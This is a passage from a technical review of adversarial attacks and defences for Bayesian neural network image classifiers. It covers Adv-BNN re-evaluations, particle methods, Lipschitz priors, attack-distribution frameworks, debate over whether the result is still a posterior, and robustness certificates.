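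The same paper reports that a Bayesian network without adversarial training was no more robust than an ordinary one, and concludes that using a Bayesian network has no defensive effect by itself. Its transfer experiment supports this conclusion. Perturbations made on the ordinary network reduced the Bayesian network's accuracy by about 85% as much as a direct attack did, and the figure was about the same in the other direction. Among the three defended networks (adversarially trained, Adv-BNN, and one with random noise in its layers), the figure was 50% to 60%.

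The baseline on CIFAR-10 looks weak. A year earlier, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network had kept 50.0% accuracy under seven-step PGD at a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031. Their network had a different design and faced a slightly smaller budget, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but Adv-BNN's 45.4% is not clearly better. Feng and colleagues cite RobustBench, a standardised benchmark of defences, as the current reference for robustness at the usual budgets. A Bayesian method should therefore be compared with the strongest adversarially trained networks there as well as with its own authors' baseline.

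### What remained after an averaged attack

In *Comment on Adv-BNN*, Zimmermann made two changes to the test on STL-10. He averaged the gradient over several draws at each step of the attack, and he tuned the adversarial training of the single network. He also trained a new Adv-BNN with the averaged attack. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Network | No attack | 0.035, one draw | 0.035, averaged | 0.07, one draw | 0.07, averaged |
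|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single, adversarially trained | 53.9 | 30.6 | Not needed | 10.8 | Not needed |
| Adv-BNN | 59.9 | 37.6 | 30.3 | 21.1 | 8.6 |
| Adv-BNN trained with the averaged attack | 53.2 | 38.2 | 31.2 | 31.2 | 13.4 |

At a budget of 0.035, Adv-BNN originally led by 10.2 points on this dataset. Using the averaged attack reduced that lead by 7.3 points, and using the better baseline reduced it by another 3.2, leaving Adv-BNN 0.3 points behind. At a budget of 0.07, it was 2.2 points behind.

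Training with the averaged attack put the Bayesian network slightly ahead again, by 0.6 points at the smaller budget and 2.6 at the larger. This makes sense, because a network trained against a weak attack learns to resist the wrong perturbations. Zimmermann does not consider the lead significant and says the choice of training settings could explain it. The lead may also be overstated, because his attack averages the gradients of separate losses. An attack on the loss of the averaged prediction might have further lowered the results in both Bayesian rows.

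His table still shows one possible advantage for the Bayesian network. The original Adv-BNN matched the tuned single network at a budget of 0.035 and was six points more accurate on clean images. Tuning had made the single network more robust but lowered its clean accuracy from the 63.2% in Liu and colleagues' version. The Bayesian network may therefore offer a slightly better tradeoff between clean and robust accuracy. Testing this would require training both kinds of network at several settings and plotting one accuracy against the other.

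Zimmermann tested only STL-10, because he found problems in the published code for the other datasets. His result gives good reason to doubt the 14 points on CIFAR-10, but he did not measure how many of them are real. Dbouk and Shanbhag's random-draw experiments suggest that having several robust networks brings a modest benefit of about four points on CIFAR-10.

### Draws that collapse onto one solution

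Doan, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Learning with Information Gain Provably Bounds Risk*, argue that Adv-BNN gained too little robustness because the networks it samples are too similar. Its single Gaussian settles on one of the posterior's many peaks, a failure they call mode collapse.

Their method replaces the Gaussian with $n$ complete networks, called particles, and trains them together by Stein variational gradient descent. Each particle $w_i$ moves by

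$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \eta \sum_{j=1}^{n} \Big( k(w_j, w_i)\, \nabla_{w_j} L(w_j) - \frac{\gamma}{n}\, \nabla_{w_j} k(w_j, w_i) \Big)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $k(w_j, w_i) = \exp(-\|w_j - w_i\|^2 / 2h^2)$ measures how close two particles are. The part with $\nabla L$ moves each particle towards a lower loss, using its neighbours' gradients as well as its own. The part with $\gamma$ pushes particles apart.

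The push acts on weights, but a defender needs networks that behave differently. Swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes the weights but not the function the network computes. Two particles can therefore be far apart in weight space and have identical adversarial examples. A finite set of particles is also similar to a deep ensemble, and an attacker who knows all of them can compute the gradient of their averaged prediction without sampling error.

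The method's other part is a penalty on information gain, which is the mutual information used earlier to measure disagreement between draws. The training loss becomes

$$L(x_{\mathrm{adv}}, y) + \lambda\, \big| I(x) - I(x_{\mathrm{adv}}) \big|$$

where $I(x)$ is the mutual information at the clean image and $I(x_{\mathrm{adv}})$ is its value at the attacked one. Doan and colleagues reason that a robust model should learn as much from an attacked image as from the original. They also prove that lowering the penalty brings the risk on adversarial images close to the risk on clean ones, assuming that the two kinds of image have sufficiently similar distributions.

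The penalty cannot ensure this alone. Suppose two draws both give the true label 0.95 on the clean image and 0.05 on the attacked one. The draws agree on each image, so the mutual information and the penalty are both zero, although the attack has succeeded. The cross-entropy term has to prevent such failures. The penalty also hinders a defender who rejects uncertain inputs. If an attack fools only one of the two draws, the mutual information rises from zero to roughly 0.5. A detector relies on this rise, but training with the penalty teaches the network to suppress it.

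Doan and colleagues report robustness up to 20% better than both adversarial training and Adv-BNN, under PGD with a budget of 0.035 on CIFAR-10 and STL-10. They knew of Zimmermann's criticism and write that plain PGD does not apply directly to a Bayesian network. The attack they use in training averages gradients over the particles. This reduces the noise of a single draw, but the attack is still weaker than one on the averaged prediction because it averages the particles' separate losses. Feng and colleagues call the observation about collapse interesting but did not re-test the method, so the 20% figure rests on Doan and colleagues' own tests.

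### Limiting sensitivity through the prior

A defender might avoid the extra computation of adversarial training by choosing a prior that keeps the network's output from changing quickly. Blaas and Roberts (2021), in *The Effect of Prior Lipschitz Continuity on the Adversarial Robustness*, tried this with small fully connected networks and variational inference. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of a change in its output to the change in input that caused it. If the constant is $K$ and the attacker moves the image by at most $\epsilon$, the output changes by at most $K\epsilon$. Blaas and Roberts prove that a smaller prior variance lowers an upper bound on this constant for the averaged prediction.

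They trained on 5,000 images and attacked with 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.1. Sensitivity in the table is the largest ratio they found between test images, measured on the logits:

| Dataset | Prior variance | Sensitivity | Clean accuracy | Loss under attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.01 | 0.0 | 10.0% | 2.3 | 10.0% |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 28.4 | 94.5% | 3.6 | 23.6% |
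| MNIST | 1 | 55.8 | 94.8% | 6.6 | 30.9% |
| MNIST | 10 | 224.7 | 93.3% | 18.5 | 20.5% |
| FashionMNIST | 0.01 | 0.0 | 8.8% | 2.3 | 8.8% |
| FashionMNIST | 0.1 | 26.8 | 83.4% | 6.9 | 6.2% |
| FashionMNIST | 1 | 75.3 | 82.7% | 19.0 | 8.3% |
| FashionMNIST | 10 | 177.4 | 80.5% | 17.5 | 8.8% |

With the narrowest prior, the network gives the same answer for every image, so it is perfectly stable but useless. Its loss of 2.3, the natural logarithm of ten, is what a uniform guess among ten classes would produce. Among the networks that learned something, a narrower prior always lowered the sensitivity and usually lowered the loss under attack, but it did not reliably raise accuracy. The best MNIST network had a prior variance of 1, and on FashionMNIST no network did better than chance. These results are more mixed than the simple trade-off between robustness and fit that Feng and colleagues draw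 from them.

A network resists an attack when the true class's logit exceeds every other logit by more than the attack can remove, so this margin matters as much as the sensitivity. Dividing all of a single network's logits by ten cuts both its sensitivity and its margin tenfold, which leaves every decision unchanged. Blaas and Roberts consider whether smaller logits explain the lower sensitivity and find it less likely, because the loss under attack mostly fell along with the sensitivity. But dividing the logits would also lower that loss, because a fooled network has a high loss when it is confident, and smaller logits make it less confident without correcting its prediction.

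### A distribution over attacks

The methods above assume that the attacker always finds the worst perturbation. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, treat the attack itself as uncertain. A distribution $p(x' \mid x, w)$, which they call a channel, describes how an attacker might turn the clean image $x$ into $x'$. For training, they assume that the label depends on the attacked image and average over the channel:

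$$p(y \mid x, w) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p(x' \mid x, w)}\; p(y \mid x', w)$$

They fit the resulting posterior by variational inference. If the channel always returns the worst perturbation and a single network replaces the posterior, the method reduces to ordinary adversarial training. They also derive a prediction-time defence that infers what the clean image probably was. Its simplest version compares the input with every training image, so the defender has to keep the whole training set available.

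Arce and colleagues tested classification on MNIST with a small convolutional network. The attacker could move an image by a straight-line distance of 2, which is mild compared with the distance of up to 8.4 that the usual per-pixel budget of 0.3 allows. The table shows accuracy without an attack and under 50 steps of PGD:

| Defence | No attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 6% |
| Conventional adversarial training | 87% | 14% |
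| One-step attacks with added noise, plus clean images | 96% | 67% |
| Mixture of several random attacks | 97% | 70% |
| Attacks from a learned network, plus clean images | 96% | 60% |
| Attacks from a learned network only | 59% | 47% |
| Inferring the clean image, adaptive version | 89% | 81% |

Adding noise to the training attack appears to raise accuracy from 14% to 67%. Much of that gap may come from the baseline, which was trained on one-step attacks instead of the usual PGD. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network kept 89.3% accuracy under a strong attack with a per-pixel budget of 0.3. The two experiments use different kinds of budget, which permit different perturbations, but careful adversarial training normally achieves more than 14% on MNIST.

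They also used an attack called PGD+, which left the undefended network with 53% accuracy, compared with 6% under plain PGD. Feng and colleagues' PGD+ lowers the network's uncertainty after changing its prediction. The version here raises it, which tends to push the image back towards the decision boundary and sometimes across it, so plain PGD is a more informative test of accuracy. This version of PGD+ suits a separate test in the paper, in which the attacker wants the defender to reject genuine digits and accept pictures of clothing. The mixture and the learned attack did best in that test.

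The framework also covers regression, which most work on adversarial examples leaves out. The researchers predicted the quality of wines, again with an attack distance of 2. PGD raised the undefended network's typical error from 0.75 to 15.19 and the adversarially trained network's from 0.76 to 6.46. The error under attack was 1.09 after training on the mixture of attacks and 0.90 after training on the learned attack. On a dataset about the energy efficiency of buildings, the error rose under attack from 2.27 to 2.93 with training on the mixture and from 2.41 to 6.26 with adversarial training.

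Every network in these tests, including the baselines, has a distribution over its weights. The experiments therefore support training on varied attacks, but they do not show whether a single network with fixed weights would do as well if trained on the same attacks.

### Whether the result is still a posterior

Feng and colleagues object that these methods are no longer Bayesian inference. Variational inference approximates the posterior because its objective equals the KL divergence to that posterior plus a constant. Replacing the training images with adversarial ones breaks this equality, so the fitted distribution no longer approximates the same posterior. Feng and colleagues also complain that this research tests only accuracy, not the uncertainty estimates that people choose Bayesian networks for.

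A supporter can reply that the new objective has an exact posterior of its own. Let $\ell(w)$ be any loss on the training data. For every distribution $q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_q\, \ell(w) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p\big) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, q^{*}\big) - \ln Z, \qquad q^{*}(w) = \frac{p(w)\, e^{-\ell(w)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes $q^*$ sum to one. Minimising the left side therefore means approximating $q^*$. If $\ell$ is the negative log-likelihood, $q^*$ is the ordinary posterior. If $\ell$ is the worst-case loss within the budget, $q^*$ is a posterior that favours robust networks. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) takes this approach, which statisticians call generalised Bayesian inference.

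Adv-BNN does not quite fit the formula, because its attacker chooses a single perturbation for all the networks drawn from $q$. Each network's loss then depends on the whole distribution $q$, so there is no fixed $\ell(w)$ to put into the exponent. Choosing the worst perturbation for each network separately would give a fixed $\ell(w)$, but the training would then be against an attacker with more freedom than a real one.

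The worst-case loss also does not correspond to a likelihood. Suppose the attacker can move the probability of "cat" anywhere between 0.3 and 0.8 within the budget, and "dog" is the only other class. The worst-case probability is 0.3 if the label is "cat" and 0.2 if it is "dog". These add up to 0.5, but the probabilities that a likelihood assigns to the possible labels must sum to one. Averaging over a channel, as Arce and colleagues do, gives probabilities that sum to one if the channel does not depend on the label. Their adversarial-training limit breaks this condition because its perturbation is the worst one for the true label.

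Arce and colleagues make a more basic criticism of *Bayesian Adversarial Learning*, a 2018 paper by Ye and Zhu. The paper's method alternates between sampling a network, with low-loss networks more probable, and sampling an attacked dataset, with high-loss datasets more probable. If both conditional distributions came from one joint distribution, its probability would have to both fall and rise as the loss increases. No such distribution exists in general, so the alternating samples do not come from any posterior. Arce and colleagues add that this does not settle how well the method works in practice.

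The same applies to the whole objection. A defender who only wants accurate answers can judge a method by its robust accuracy, and ordinary variational posteriors are already crude approximations. The objection matters more to someone who reads a probability of 0.7 as a reasonable degree of belief given the data, because after adversarial training that probability also depends on the attacker assumed in training.

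### Two properties to certify

Running an attack gives an upper limit on robust accuracy, and a certificate gives a lower one. For a Bayesian network, there are two different properties to prove. One is the probability that a draw is safe, meaning that it answers correctly whatever the attacker does:

$$P_{\mathrm{safe}}(x) = P_w\big(w \text{ is right at } x + \delta \text{ for every } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon\big)$$

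The other is that the averaged decision is safe, which holds if the averaged probability of the true label stays above one half:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathbb{E}_w\, p_w(x + \delta) > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

A defender who answers each query with one random draw needs a high $P_{\mathrm{safe}}$, which is a lower bound on the chance of a correct answer. A defender who averages over draws needs the averaged decision to be robust, and neither property implies the other. In the earlier example with 784 pixels and a budget of 0.1, an attacker can fool almost every draw with a perturbation chosen for that draw, so $P_{\mathrm{safe}}$ is close to zero, yet no attack changes the average. Conversely, suppose 60% of draws are safe but never give the true label a probability above 0.55, and one perturbation lowers that probability to 0.01 in the remaining draws. The average under that perturbation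 is at most 0.334, so in a two-class problem the averaged decision is wrong although most draws are safe.

### Bounds over boxes of weights

One way to certify a distribution is to use interval arithmetic. The defender chooses a range of values for each weight, which defines a box in weight space, and computes the range of outputs for all networks in the box and all images in the epsilon-ball at once.

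In a simple example, a unit has two inputs, each between 0.4 and 0.6. If the first weight lies between 0.8 and 1.2, its product with the input lies between 0.32 and 0.72. If the second weight lies between −0.3 and 0.1, its product lies between −0.18 and 0.06. The sum is then between 0.14 and 0.78. A ReLU leaves this range unchanged because it is positive, and the next layer takes it as input. If the true class still has the highest score at the last layer in the worst case, every network with weights in these weight ranges classifies every permitted image correctly.

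The probability of the box under a variational posterior is easy to compute when the weights are independent, since it is the product of the probabilities of the separate ranges. It is a lower bound on $P_{\mathrm{safe}}$, and the defender can add up several boxes that do not overlap. For the averaged decision, let $\underline{p}_j$ be the lowest probability that any network in box $H_j$ can give the true label. The rest of the weight space contributes at least zero, so

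$$\min_{\delta} \mathbb{E}_w\, p_w(x + \delta) \;\ge\; \sum_j P(H_j)\, \underline{p}_j$$

The example with 784 pixels shows how much such bounds can lose. Its weights have a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the logit on the clean image is 1. A single box centred on the mean gives these results:

| Half-width of the box | Share of draws covered | Budget certified for those draws |
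|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 12% | 0.0080 |
| 4 standard deviations | 95% | 0.0061 |
| 5 standard deviations | Over 99.9% | 0.0049 |

Actually, 95% of draws are safe up to a budget of about 0.030, five times the certified value. The bound is loose because the calculation lets all the weights take their most harmful values at once, which almost never happens in a real draw.

The problem gets worse as the network grows. A box that extends four standard deviations either side of the mean for each weight covers 94% of the distribution for 1,000 independent weights, but only 0.2% for 100,000. The defender then has to widen the box, which loosens the bounds, or use a very large number of boxes.

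A sampling approach avoids the boxes. The defender samples networks, certifies each one with a method for ordinary networks, and counts how many pass. By a standard inequality, about 1,060 samples are enough to estimate the share that pass to within five percentage points with 99% confidence, however many weights the network has. The estimate is not guaranteed to be that accurate, and each sampled network needs its own certificate.

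### The benefit these bounds leave out

Smaller boxes improve the bound on the averaged decision only up to a point. The bound takes the worst perturbation for each box separately, so as the boxes shrink it approaches $\mathbb{E}_w \min_\delta p_w(x+\delta)$, the average when the attacker can choose a different perturbation for each draw. In the example at a budget of 0.1, this limit is about 0.10. The true worst case for the average is higher, at 0.55, because the attacker must use the same perturbation for every draw.

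Averaging can protect a classifier because the sampled networks have different worst-case perturbations, but a certificate built this way does not account for those differences. It can certify a Bayesian network whose sampled networks are each robust, but it cannot be used to confirm the claim by Bortolussi and colleagues that averaging vulnerable networks can produce a robust classifier. Proving that claim would require a bound on how a single perturbation, shared by all the sampled networks, affects the whole distribution.

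### Published certificates and the faulty attacks

Blaas and Roberts cite work by Cardelli and colleagues (2019) and Wicker and colleagues (2020) that derives probabilistic or statistical guarantees for Bayesian networks. *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2021) went further and changed the training objective to make the posterior itself more robust. Doan and colleagues describe the perturbation budgets it certifies as small. Feng and colleagues say that certified defences in general give guarantees only for perturbations much smaller than the usual ones.

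The certificates in *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* bound the expected loss under attack on new data, averaged over all inputs, and do not guarantee anything about a particular image. They come from PAC-Bayes theory, like the bound on majority votes discussed earlier. The paper describes them as the first rigorous certificates for an adversarially robust posterior, but they cover linear regression, which is much simpler than a deep network.

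Feng and colleagues found that the attack code of the 2021 paper by Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues applied softmax twice and averaged gradients over separate losses. Both faults inflate the accuracy measured under attack, but they do not by themselves invalidate a certificate, because interval bounds use neither an attack nor a gradient. A certificate would be wrong only if the program computing the bounds were itself faulty, for example if it rounded the ends of an interval inwards.

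Certified accuracy can never exceed accuracy under a real attack on the same network at the same budget, so either figure can still be used to check the other. If Feng and colleagues are right that a corrected attack would reduce the accuracy of the paper's HMC network to around 6% on FashionMNIST at a budget of 0.1, no valid certificate for that network at that budget can cover more than about 6% of the images.
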